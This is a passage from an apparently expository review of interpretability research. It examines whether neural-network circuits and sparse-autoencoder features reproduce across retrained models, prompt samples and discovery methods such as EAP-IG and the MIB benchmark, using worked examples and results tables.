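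A component's role may change during training even though its address stays the same. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 heads, saved at different points in training. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient to carry the answer. The size of this set changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive versions with nearly equal accuracy. The search may have missed smaller sets in some of these cases, but 33 of the changes are certain because a single head was sufficient in one version and no single head was sufficient in the other.

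### Two trainings of the same design

If researchers train the same design again from a different random start, even the addresses stop corresponding. Two tiny networks, each with one input x and two neurons, show why:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | 2 × neuron 1 + 5 × neuron 2 |
| Network B | max(0, −x) | max(0, x) | 5 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 |

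Both networks output 6 when x is 3, and 5 when x is −1. Their outputs match for every input because B is A with its neurons in the other order. But the circuit for positive inputs runs through neuron 1 in A and neuron 2 in B. Comparing the two circuits' edges by address therefore gives a Jaccard overlap of zero, even though the networks work in the same way.

This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 12 units has about 479 million possible orders. Edge weights are also unreliable for matching, since doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output of these networks unchanged. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that an attention head's number within its layer is just as arbitrary. The head's layer is more informative, because layers run in a fixed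 order.

Retrained models also differ in ways that reordering their parts can't undo. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ten Pythia-160m models that differed only in their random seed had similar abilities. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model but only 23.6% in another. Each figure is for the best of all 144 heads, wherever it was in the model, so a change in the heads' positions can't explain the difference.

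Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by what they attend to. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each GPT-2-small design, then ran the same prompts through every copy. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. They could compare the patterns because both copies received the same tokens, which serve as known pairs, somewhat like the seeds in the worm graphs.

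The measure of similarity was the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In an eight-layer model, the best matches had an average cosine of 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Matches were better in models trained with weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and worse on longer prompts.

A high score does not always identify a single matching head. Early-layer heads resemble other heads in their own layer, so several might match equally well. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, but good matches for them are harder to find. An attention pattern also shows only where a head gets its information, so two heads that attend to the same token may pass on different information.

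Trott lists five ways components of two models might correspond: function, position, when they appear in training, relations to other components, and geometric arrangement. To test some of these, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, using nine random seeds for each size. The heads developed at very similar times, starting around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more.

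Trott chose the heads by their attention, so their timing is a real finding, but it would be circular to report that they all attend to the previous token. The same risk arises with induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before and, by definition, work with a previous-token head. If a researcher identifies induction heads by looking for that link, finding the link in a second model is not further evidence that the circuits match.

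### When the nodes are learned

Feature dictionaries bring the naming problem back even within one model. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few features at a time:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

A dictionary's encoder calculates the feature strengths, nearly all of which are zero, and its decoder stores the feature directions. Training a second dictionary on the same model can produce different features, and therefore different nodes.

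In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the features differ between two sparse autoencoders. They trained both on one MLP of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average similarity across pairs. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

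By this rule, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. The rule is unlikely to count many chance matches, because a random direction's best match among 32,768 others in Pythia's 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.16.

Across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore reappear much more reliably than others.

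*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model was different and the matching rule used only the decoder. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

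Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. But together they covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise.

For example, one dictionary might have three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart, and a second might have the same three rotated by 60°. Each direction in the second has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest ones in the first, so no feature reappears under the 0.7 rule, yet either set can describe every point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with known features. The dictionaries reliably recovered the features that pointed in independent directions, but those crowded into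 one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

A convincing description of a feature cannot replace this check. One feature that Paulo and Belrose could not match clearly represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but a much smaller share of the features was stable.

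### Attempts at more consistent dictionaries

The design of the dictionary makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2:

| Type | Features active at once | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
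| JumpReLU, with a learned cutoff for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more repeatable dictionaries explain less of the activations. Some of their consistency may come from leaving out the parts that are hard to describe consistently.

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues favour TopK in *Position* (2025) and report a consistency score of about 0.80. That score is an average similarity after matching, so it does not mean 80% of features were shared. Brzozowski and Chung suggest in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that such conflicts depend partly on what researchers vary between runs and which features they count.

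Their main example is the archetypal autoencoder, which builds its features from fixed points in the data. Its developers reported unusually consistent results, but every run had started with the same decoder directions, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training began. The agreement came from a shared source, as it did with the matching columns from N2U. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starts instead, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK ones.

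Cosine similarity can also be misleading because activations often share a large average component, which makes unrelated directions look alike. For the data points that Brzozowski and Chung used as archetypes in Pythia, the average cosine was 0.362 before they subtracted this component and 0.002 afterwards.

Other attempts are more promising. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same researchers, ties each feature's encoder to its decoder and improves consistency for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which features would reappear in others. This avoids training many dictionaries, although a prediction is weaker evidence than seeing the feature reappear.

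Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Like Witvliet's voting rule, this method cannot remove a bias that all the dictionaries share.

### Attribution graphs from several organisations

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared their experience using attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Its nodes usually come from a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The paper reports that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many findings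 from Anthropic's original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For example, they gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers matched these features by meaning, based on what activates them and which outputs they promote. Such agreement supports the claim that different models use a similar intermediate step. It is weaker evidence about individual edges, because many different features could reasonably be labelled "Texas".

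Even for one model, the choice of nodes changed the explanation. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some of the features its researchers found worked only for years ending close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. This differed from an earlier account of the same behaviour. The researchers thought the narrow features probably resulted from how transcoders learn, so the difference does not necessarily mean that either group misread the model.

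Addition shows a similar problem. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. The attribution graphs instead showed features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, and that a graph for one prompt does not directly show the general method. In many graphs, the features also missed too much of the computation for researchers to trace the important circuits.

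### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Researchers studying the same model would have no dictionaries to match if they could build equally small circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this is possible in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the resulting activations into an output. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of that output as nodes. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the output coordinates.

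Circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", can be built from individual neurons or from dictionary features. With an improved attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the circuits built from dictionary features. The nonlinear function probably explains this, because it lets us reorder neurons without changing the network but not blend them freely. Individual neurons are therefore less arbitrary than coordinates of the output.

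The researchers also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features in a different model. They already knew Anthropic's groups when they chose the 23, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had sorted the neurons without knowing them. Changing each group's activity was a better test. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in the way the group's label suggested.

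Arora and colleagues report that neuron 8079 in layer 23 helps the model name a capital. Anyone with the same model can test that neuron without first obtaining the right dictionary, which is an advantage for comparisons within one model. If the model is retrained, however, neuron 8079 may have nothing to do with capitals because of permutation symmetry.

Fine-grained nodes also make the choice of prompts more important. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole heads and MLPs reused most of the same components from one input to another, with a median score of 88.6%. For circuits made of neurons, the median was 3.9%. Two groups could therefore study the same task in the same model with different prompts and report almost entirely different neurons, even if both used the same addresses to identify them.

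## Repeating one discovery method on one model

An annotator who rereads the same worm micrographs may mark different synapses, but a program that scores a model's edges twice with the same prompts and settings returns the same circuit, apart from rounding. Repeating a discovery method is therefore informative only if the researcher changes something, such as the prompts, the contrasting inputs, the ablation or the settings. Because the model stays the same, any difference between the circuits comes from that change.

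Most of the studies that do this use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching.

### How the method scores an edge

In the name-completion task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence that names Mary once and John twice, and should continue it with "Mary". Following the account by Wu and Barez, EAP-IG would find a circuit for this task in six steps:

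1. Choose a set of prompts and a measure M, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Write a corrupted partner for each prompt that lacks the important clue. Here, a third name could replace the second "John".
3. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation that each edge carries.
4. Blend the two prompts. The model receives each token as a list of numbers, so these numbers can move in m equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the original. At each step, calculate the gradient of M with respect to the edge's activation.
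5. Multiply the average gradient by the difference between the two activations:

score = (original activation − corrupted activation) × average gradient over the m steps

6. Average each edge's score over all the prompts. Keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and delete any that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit.

The blending in step 4 distinguishes EAP-IG from plain attribution patching. Suppose an edge's activation rises evenly from 0 in the corrupted prompt to 2 in the original, and M rises one-for-one with it until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Replacing the activation changes M by 1. The gradient is zero at the original prompt, so plain attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero. EAP-IG uses the average gradient along the whole path, which is 0.5, and gets the correct score of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

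The researcher chooses the prompts, their corrupted versions, the measure, the type of ablation, the number of steps, the way to combine scores and the number of edges to keep.

### New samples of the same prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit depends on which prompts are in the dataset. They used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original. Each new set omits about 37% of the original prompts. They made 100 such sets for each task, ran the discovery method on each and compared every pair of circuits. The average Jaccard overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56.

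The table shows some of their results, along with how often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| Model and task | Average overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small, completing a name | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, choosing a later year | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, completing a name | 0.39 | 66% |

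The results for GPT-2 small and for choosing a later year are the most informative. A circuit whose answers differ from the model's on most prompts is a poor account of the model, so we can learn little from its instability about circuits that work. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.67 share 80% of their edges, so that overlap is less alarming than it may look.

Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise.

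Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean (1/√100). An error of this size hardly matters for an edge that scores far above the cutoff, but it can easily move an edge near the cutoff in or out of the circuit.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying the samples and several settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half appeared in fewer than 10%. As in the worm, the circuits seem to have a small core and a much larger variable part, which a single overlap figure does not distinguish.

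Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the results in the table, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes.

### Other settings and contrasting inputs

With the prompts held fixed, changing the settings can have a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried several versions of the method on the later-year task in the chat-tuned Llama 3.2 1B:

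| Replacement activation | Way to combine scores | Edges in circuit | Overlap with first row | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 28 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 0.09 | 20% |

An overlap of 0.57 between circuits of 28 and 16 edges means that the larger contains all 16 edges of the smaller, so changing the replacement activation removed 12 edges and added none. The circuit based on the median shares only three edges with the first. An edge that matters a great deal on a minority of prompts may have little effect on the median, but it still adds to the sum. The two methods therefore measure an edge's importance somewhat differently, and the circuits' nearly equal error rates give no reason to prefer either.

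The circuit found also depends on the contrasting input. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made the contrasting prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of about 0.2. A circuit found at a single noise level may therefore show only how the model responds to noise of that strength.

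### Other wordings of the same task

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, but only 0.43 when they used the bootstrap on the same models and tasks. The lower bootstrap average is odd because the bootstrap reuses the original prompts and should be the milder change. But the Llama circuits for completing a name gave 16% wrong answers in the paraphrase test, compared with 66% in the bootstrap test. The two tests probably differed in more than the wording, so their averages are hard to compare.

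Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that wording had a much stronger effect. They used a variant of EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

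This does not directly contradict the 0.80, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb task. Averaging scores over many templates can also produce a stable circuit that describes none of them well. The differences can affect the model's output. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit for favouring plural verbs from one prompt and patched it while the model processed another, and the model then favoured singular verbs.

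A more direct test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and measure its faithfulness on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, a name-completion sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use the passive voice. They used 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit and another 200 to test it. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

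They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

At least one circuit failed in 68% of the pairs, but this total mainly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Among the other 35, at least one circuit failed in 57%. Some failures were large. In the box task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then must name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

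Edge overlap predicted poorly which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. Because overlap could not distinguish pairs in which both transferred from pairs in which only one did, measuring it does not replace testing a circuit on new prompts.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

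A circuit can also be stable because it consists of parts that every task depends on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this by measuring consistency and specificity separately. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

The researchers studied five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, name completion and school science questions. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit then consisted of all parts that appeared for at least half of the prompts. Their two measures were

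consistency = average share of a prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits

They applied both measures to circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, and to circuits made of single neurons inside the MLPs:

| Measure | Method | Whole heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
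|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's own large-block circuit did only slightly more damage than removing another task's, mainly because the circuits for different tasks contain largely the same MLPs.

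Gemma 2 2B shows how this can produce high consistency almost automatically. The model has 26 MLPs and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is about 23 parts. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLPs. If someone picked 23 of the 26 MLPs at random for every prompt, any two selections would still share at least 20. Such a list is repeatable, but it reveals little more than that the model needs most of its MLPs.

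In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task.

Large-block circuits still contain some useful information. When the researchers removed only the parts that distinguished the addition circuit from another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The other five tasks had no comparable set of parts.

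The low consistency of the neuron circuits may partly reflect noise, because each circuit was selected using a single prompt. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that circuits of 1,000 edges from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65%. For one prompt, the circuits found from some paraphrases reproduced the model's behaviour on the original wording better than the circuit found from the original itself. When this happens, two prompts can yield different circuits even if the model processes them the same way.

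### Discovery without contrasting inputs

The choice of corrupted prompts can change the circuit, so one response is to stop using them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, wrote five paraphrases for each of 100 prompts per task. For every paraphrase, they calculated how a small change to each model weight would affect the model's performance. Averaging these gradients over the five paraphrases preserves what they share and cancels some of the effects of wording.

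They then grouped the weights by layer, with attention heads and MLPs in separate groups. For each group, they used singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for most of the variation among the 100 averaged gradients. An attention head gets a high score if it contributes strongly to those directions and its group's gradients point the same way from prompt to prompt. The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices but doesn't show which edges connect them.

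To test stability, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases from two to 15 and compared the rankings with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit. They used average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. The score stayed between 0.65 and 0.68, so the number of paraphrases made little difference by this measure. However, two rankings can have the same average precision while placing different heads at the top. Zhang and colleagues also did not run a matching test on EAP-IG, so we don't know how much stability the new method gains.

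In the main comparison on the name task, the new method's average precision was 0.69, lower than the 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP-IG and its relatives. The top ten heads from both the new method and EAP-IG all belonged to the known circuit, but the new method gave too low a rank to many of the heads that detect repeated names.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly performance fell as they replaced the highest-ranked heads' activations with corrupted ones. In GPT-2 small, performance fell about as quickly with the new method's rankings as with EAP-IG's on most of the 12 tasks. On three, removing about 80% of the effect took 20 to 40 heads with the new method, compared with five to 15 with EAP-IG.

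The method also leaves some choices of contrast to the researchers. For many tasks, they still measure performance by comparing a right answer with a wrong one they chose, and they have to decide which paraphrases mean the same thing.

### Errors that every run repeats

Repetition measures stability, meaning how much a circuit changes when we vary something that should not matter. It cannot reveal an error that every run shares, just as a vote among worm annotators who use the same definition cannot reveal an error they all make.

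EAP-IG itself has an error of this kind. It gives every step between the corrupted and original prompts equal weight, even if an edge's activation barely moves during some steps and jumps during others. Wu and colleagues proved that this can put edges in the wrong order. For example, let x rise evenly from 0 to 1 as the input changes, and suppose that two edges make separate contributions to M:

| | Activation | Contribution to M | True effect of patching | EAP-IG score |
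|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | x | activation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edge B | x² | 1.2 × activation² | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Edge B has the larger effect, but its gradient is 2.4x², which averages only 0.8 along the path, so EAP-IG ranks B below A. If every prompt behaves like this one, any new sample will give the same wrong order, and the circuits will overlap perfectly.

Wu and colleagues corrected the formula by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adding up the results. This gives 1.2 for edge B. They compared the two formulas on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts per dataset, and the corrected one gave circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable. They found the error by analysing the formula, and the stability of EAP-IG's circuits alone would not have exposed it.

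The prompts can introduce a shared error too. If the right name always comes first in the sentence, a circuit that copies the first name will look correct on every new sample from the same template. Reversing the order of the names would expose the problem.

Even high faithfulness does not rule out such errors. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on a dataset that was half addition problems and half prompts from the box task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits they found for each task separately. But the method had merged two mechanisms into one diagram. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit.

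Drawing more prompts from the same half-and-half mixture would tend to produce the same merged circuit. Rai and colleagues instead propose grouping the prompts by their individual edge scores before averaging those scores, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check whether each group's circuit fails on the other groups' prompts, as it should if the model uses different mechanisms for them.

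## Comparing different discovery methods on one model

A second discovery method can expose an error that every run of the first repeats, but only if the second method does not make the same error. Discovery methods for neural networks can look as different as micrographs and fluorescent labels, but many compare the same two activations on the same prompts, so they may share errors.

### Four families of methods

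Exact patching, the most direct approach, applies activation patching to one edge at a time. ACDC turns this into a search through the graph, deleting every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set tolerance. Both need a separate run for each edge. When Seth and colleagues tried ACDC on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, it took 55 minutes, compared with about one minute for attribution patching.

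Gradient attribution estimates all these effects together. This family includes attribution patching, EAP-IG and several variants that change how the gradient passes back through the model.

Learned masks give each edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge keeps its original activation, at 0 it gets the replacement, and in between it gets a blend. Training adjusts all the numbers at once to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. This can reveal edges that matter only in combination. Training also involves random choices, so two runs can differ even if the researcher changes nothing.

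Information-flow methods examine an ordinary run without replacing any activations. They select an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, which suggests that the sender supplied much of it. A related method, contextual decomposition, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the model. Both work without corrupted prompts, but they don't test whether the model's answer would change if the edge were removed.

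| Family | Usual contrast | How it judges edges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching and search | Corrupted prompt | One at a time |
| Gradient attribution | Corrupted prompt | One at a time |
| Learned masks | Corrupted prompt or a learned constant | Together |
| Information flow | None | One at a time |

All four families assume that the chosen nodes are the right units and that one list of edges can describe every prompt in the dataset.

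### What two gradient methods share

Let Δ be an edge's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on the corrupted one, and let M be the measure of success. The two gradient scores are then

attribution patching = Δ × gradient of M at the original prompt

EAP-IG = Δ × average gradient of M between the corrupted and original prompts

Both methods use the same Δ and M and differ only in where they take the gradient. If they disagree about an edge, the gradient must change between the two prompts. If they agree, attribution patching's straight-line approximation may be adequate for that edge.

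Because both methods use the same Δ, they can miss the same part of the computation. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so changing only the second "John" in the name-completion sentence about Mary and John leaves every activation at earlier positions unchanged. Δ is zero at those positions, so both methods give a score of zero to anything the model computes at the word "Mary", although the model could hardly answer "Mary" without that word. Exact patching also gives a score of zero, and keeping that computation does not improve a mask trained on the same prompt pairs.

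If two annotators work from the same set of prints and a slice is missing, both will record no synapses there, however carefully they look. Two gradient methods are more like these annotators than like a micrograph and a fluorescent label. Switching to a method from another family helps only if that method also uses a different contrast.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to test circuit discovery methods on different tasks and with different scores, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test with four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version. The researchers keep one set of test prompts private, and its name-completion prompts contain names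 and objects that appear in none of the public prompts.

Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and two scores summarize it:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, where the circuit matches the full model. Zero is best.

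Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 20% of the edges, 2 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Joining the points with straight lines, and treating the jump at 20% as the start of the rise, gives

CPR = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × (0 + 2)/2 + 0.5 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1.05

CMD = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1)/2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.75

Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Here the CPR looks excellent because the overshoot at 50% makes up for the failures at smaller sizes. The CMD is no better than the one Mueller and colleagues got by ranking GPT-2 small's edges at random.

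Both scores give little weight to small circuits. Those with up to 5% of the edges cover only 5% of the horizontal axis, but they are the ones researchers are most likely to draw and explain.

Some of the CMD results are:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
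| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

EAP-IG did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

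The low ranking of information flow is harder to interpret. The benchmark tests every circuit by replacing activations outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use the same replacement. The ranking shows that information flow is poor at predicting the effects of this replacement, but it doesn't establish that the edges it finds are wrong.

### Combining methods

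The BlackboxNLP research workshop held a competition on this benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team tested whether several methods work better together than alone (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*).

Their parallel version averages the scores that attribution patching and two forms of EAP-IG give each edge. This worked better than taking the highest score, which is like accepting an edge if any method selects it, or the lowest, which is like requiring all of them to agree. Their sequential version initializes a learned mask with EAP-IG's scores and then trains it for 1,000 steps. A hybrid version averages the trained mask's scores with the three gradient scores.

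The CPR on the private test prompts was:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

The parallel version improved on both name tasks, but a loss on multiple choice, which has only 50 test prompts, cancelled those gains. Averaging, like the vote among worm annotators, cannot remove shared errors, and these three methods share Δ. The two versions with a learned mask did better, and the hybrid improved the average by 15%.

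The average CMD did not improve, at 0.03 for EAP-IG and the hybrid and 0.04 for the other two methods. The two scores must describe different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.59 would be at least 0.59 away from the model on average. This is probably because edges can have positive or negative scores. Ranking them by signed score favours edges that help the right answer, while ranking them by size favours edges with a large influence in either direction.

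So a higher CPR doesn't prove that the additional edges are correct. Suppose an edge in the model reduces the right answer's lead by 0.5. A circuit that omits this edge will perform better and may get a higher CPR, but it will describe the model less accurately. The sequential version also had an advantage on this metric, because Mondorf and colleagues chose its training settings to give the lowest CMD minus CPR on a separate set of prompts.

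They also tried adding information flow, but left it out because its results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG's. Leaving it out makes sense in a competition, but for cross-checking it removes the method whose assumptions differ most from the others'.

According to Arad and colleagues, another team used disagreement more directly, by resampling the training prompts and discarding edges whose scores kept changing sign. With two further changes to how it selected edges, this team matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG's CMD in most tests. But on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B, its CMD was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third team scored whole paths instead of single edges. Its CMD for name completion was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the most-studied model, but 0.57 in Qwen.

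### Where the rankings disagree

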